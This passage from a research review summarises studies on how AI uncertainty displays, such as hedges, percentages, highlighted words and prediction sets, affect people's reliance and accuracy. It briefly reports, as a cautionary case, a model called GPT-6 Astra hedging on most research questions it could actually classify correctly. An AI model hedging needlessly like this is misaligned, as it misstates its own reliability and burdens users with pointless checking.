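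These participants also saw three levels of expressed confidence, which the researchers assigned without regard to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to a confidence of 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. The improvement, shown in the last row of the table, is somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, however, the average result over all cut-offs was still better than the result for ordinary explanations. No participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, so the study can't show whether people would learn to trust one.

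In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their judgement of the model but not the accuracy of their own answers. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. A warning that the model may be wrong is of little use to people who have no other way to find the answer. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

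### What "I'm not sure" does to reliance

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, split 404 people into four groups and asked them to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. Three of the groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. In two of these three groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

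| Group | Agreed with the system | Right | Confidence in its answers (1–5) | Wish to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and lowered agreement, confidence and the wish to use the system, all by statistically significant amounts. Impersonal hedges had no significant effects. But this is weak evidence that first-person wording works better, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy.

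First-person and impersonal hedges may work differently. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the system's unhedged answers and 70.9% of its hedged ones. The drop in the first-person group was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and not significant. First-person hedges seem to have made people more careful about the system as a whole. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, 43.6% of participants' answers in the first-person group were still right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge and 32.8% in the impersonal group. People in the first-person group were also more likely to attribute the system's uncertainty to its own limits (21% compared with 7%), while those in the impersonal group more often attributed it to hard questions or conflicting sources. This resembles the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

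Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. It helped by prompting people to check. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Checking was worthwhile because half of the system's answers were wrong. With a system that was right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly waste the user's time.

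How much people rely on a machine's answer can depend heavily on the phrase that introduces it. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people rarely relied on answers with the strongest hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" (4% of the time). They relied on answers 68% of the time after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". The rate for "I'm pretty sure it's" was only 52%, but the 16-point difference from "I'm fairly sure it's" could be chance, since all the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase.

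### Percentages and highlighted words

Numbers are less vague than words, but the evidence that they help is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which showing a system's numerical confidence improved people's performance. A more recent experiment with a language model found no reliable gain in accuracy.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, and a third saw a percentage for each step of the argument. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, darker where the token probability was lower.

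Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. The percentages did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Percentages for each step also led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, even though the display was meant to encourage caution. People may have assumed from the detailed breakdown that someone had already checked the answer.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the method, because the shading came from token probabilities and the percentages from the model's own statements. Villavicencio and colleagues also kept cases where the model was confidently wrong, which users would also encounter in practice. Better estimates might have helped more. Source links can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they did little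 to support the answer.

### Choosing from a prediction set

A prediction set conveys a model's uncertainty by listing several possible answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. The tasks were to name objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, label the emotion in Reddit comments, and classify names in sentences. Participants had either no help, a list of the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal prediction set. The sets contained the right label about as often as the lists but were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

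People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given fixed lists and 67.2% for the model's top answer. The model's top answer was more accurate than the people using its help on two of the three tasks.

Part of the sets' benefit may come from showing people the model's best guess. A set with only one label does this, and the sets helped most in those cases. The fixed lists did not show which of their three labels the model ranked highest. The trial had no group that saw a single answer, so it did not test this explanation directly.

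*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) describes an experiment in which 600 people labeled photographs using 1,000 possible classes. One group saw the model's top answer, one saw its top ten answers, one saw a conformal set, and one had no help. On easy photographs, people who saw conformal sets were no more accurate than those who saw the other two displays, and sometimes less accurate. The sets had some advantage on photographs with distortions such as blur or snow.

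The test photographs suggest why. In one group of easy, undistorted photographs, the model's top answer was always right, but the sets contained an average of 19.5 labels, which made the correct one harder to find. In one group of hard, distorted photographs, the top answer was never right. The list of ten contained the right label 60% of the time, while the sets contained it 90% of the time but averaged 30 labels.

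It is also unclear how to use a prediction set. A user who acts when a calibrated probability is above 80% knows to act at 85%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set gives no such rule. With {cat, dog} at 90% coverage, the user doesn't know how the 90% divides between the two. Coverage is also easy to misread. In the emotion task, the screen showed "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" followed by the labels. That was true on average across comments, but Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold for comments with large sets.

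One solution is to require people to choose a label from the classifier's prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people and photographs from 16 classes. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8%. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could also pick a label outside it, at every competitive error-rate setting.

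A person who must choose from a prediction set that omits the right label is certain to be wrong. At 90% coverage, about 100 sets in 1,000 omit it. If people would have labelled 60 of those 100 photographs correctly on their own, the system causes 60 new errors, even if it prevents more elsewhere. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) propose a way to limit how often the system causes such errors, and find that stricter limits somewhat reduce average accuracy.

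### How often a system should hedge

A hedge is useful only if it separates doubtful answers from reliable ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges the answers it is least confident in. The example numbers below are for a model whose confidence is informative but imperfect.

| Answers hedged | Errors among them | Error rate, hedged | Error rate, not hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
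| 0 | 0 | – | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 17% |
| 30 | 15 | 50% | 7% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | – |

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. If it hedges all of them, the hedges don't help the reader find the errors. A reader who checks every answer finds one error in every five checks and may soon stop checking. If the model hedges only five answers and four of those are wrong, each warning is worth heeding, but the other 16 errors carry no warning. If it hedges 30, it marks 15 of the errors, but the reader has to make 30 checks to find them. The best rate of hedging depends on how much effort a check takes compared with the harm an error does. A model that is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones gives better results at every rate between hedging nothing and hedging everything.

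Constant hedging is a risk. In Zyskind's test, GPT-6 Astra hedged about most of the unstudied research questions, even though it could classify nearly all of them correctly. It is harder to tell from these experiments whether people learn to ignore frequent hedges, because Kim and colleagues' participants saw only four each. Even so, those who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, and one called it "very non-committal".

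### Numbers, words or no answer

Numbers suit readers who need a threshold, such as the user who should act only above 80% confidence. They also make a system's calibration easy to check. Words are less precise, but Kim and colleagues cite research in which people preferred them and found them more intuitive. Their own experiment also shows that words can change what people do. The climate study supports using both, such as "likely (about 70%)", though none of the language-model experiments described here tested that combination.

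None of these studies tested abstention directly, but a system that declines to answer leaves its user in much the same position as the people in Kim and colleagues' study who had no system. Those people were right 77.9% of the time on the four questions that the system answered correctly, and 64.7% of the time on the four it got wrong. In the group shown first-person hedges, the figures were 89.2% and 52.0% when the answer was hedged, and 92.2% and 43.6% when it was plain. Weighting the two figures in each pair by the chances that the system is right and wrong gives a rough estimate of the reader's accuracy.

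| Chance that the system is right | No answer | Hedged answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 63% | 58% |
| 65% | 73% | 76% | 75% |
| 90% | 77% | 85% | 87% |

On these figures, the system should abstain when its chance of being right is below about 53%, hedge between 53% and 74%, and answer plainly above that. The exact cut-offs are unreliable because they come from eight questions and separate statistical estimates, and the questions the system got wrong may have been harder for people too. Participants could also search the web, and 93% of answers in the group without a system relied on doing so. Abstaining would be less useful to someone who can't look anything up.

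People might also respond differently to a system whose hedges had proved reliable over months of use. Records of real conversations can't easily settle this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that such records show what users write next but little about what they believe or decide.
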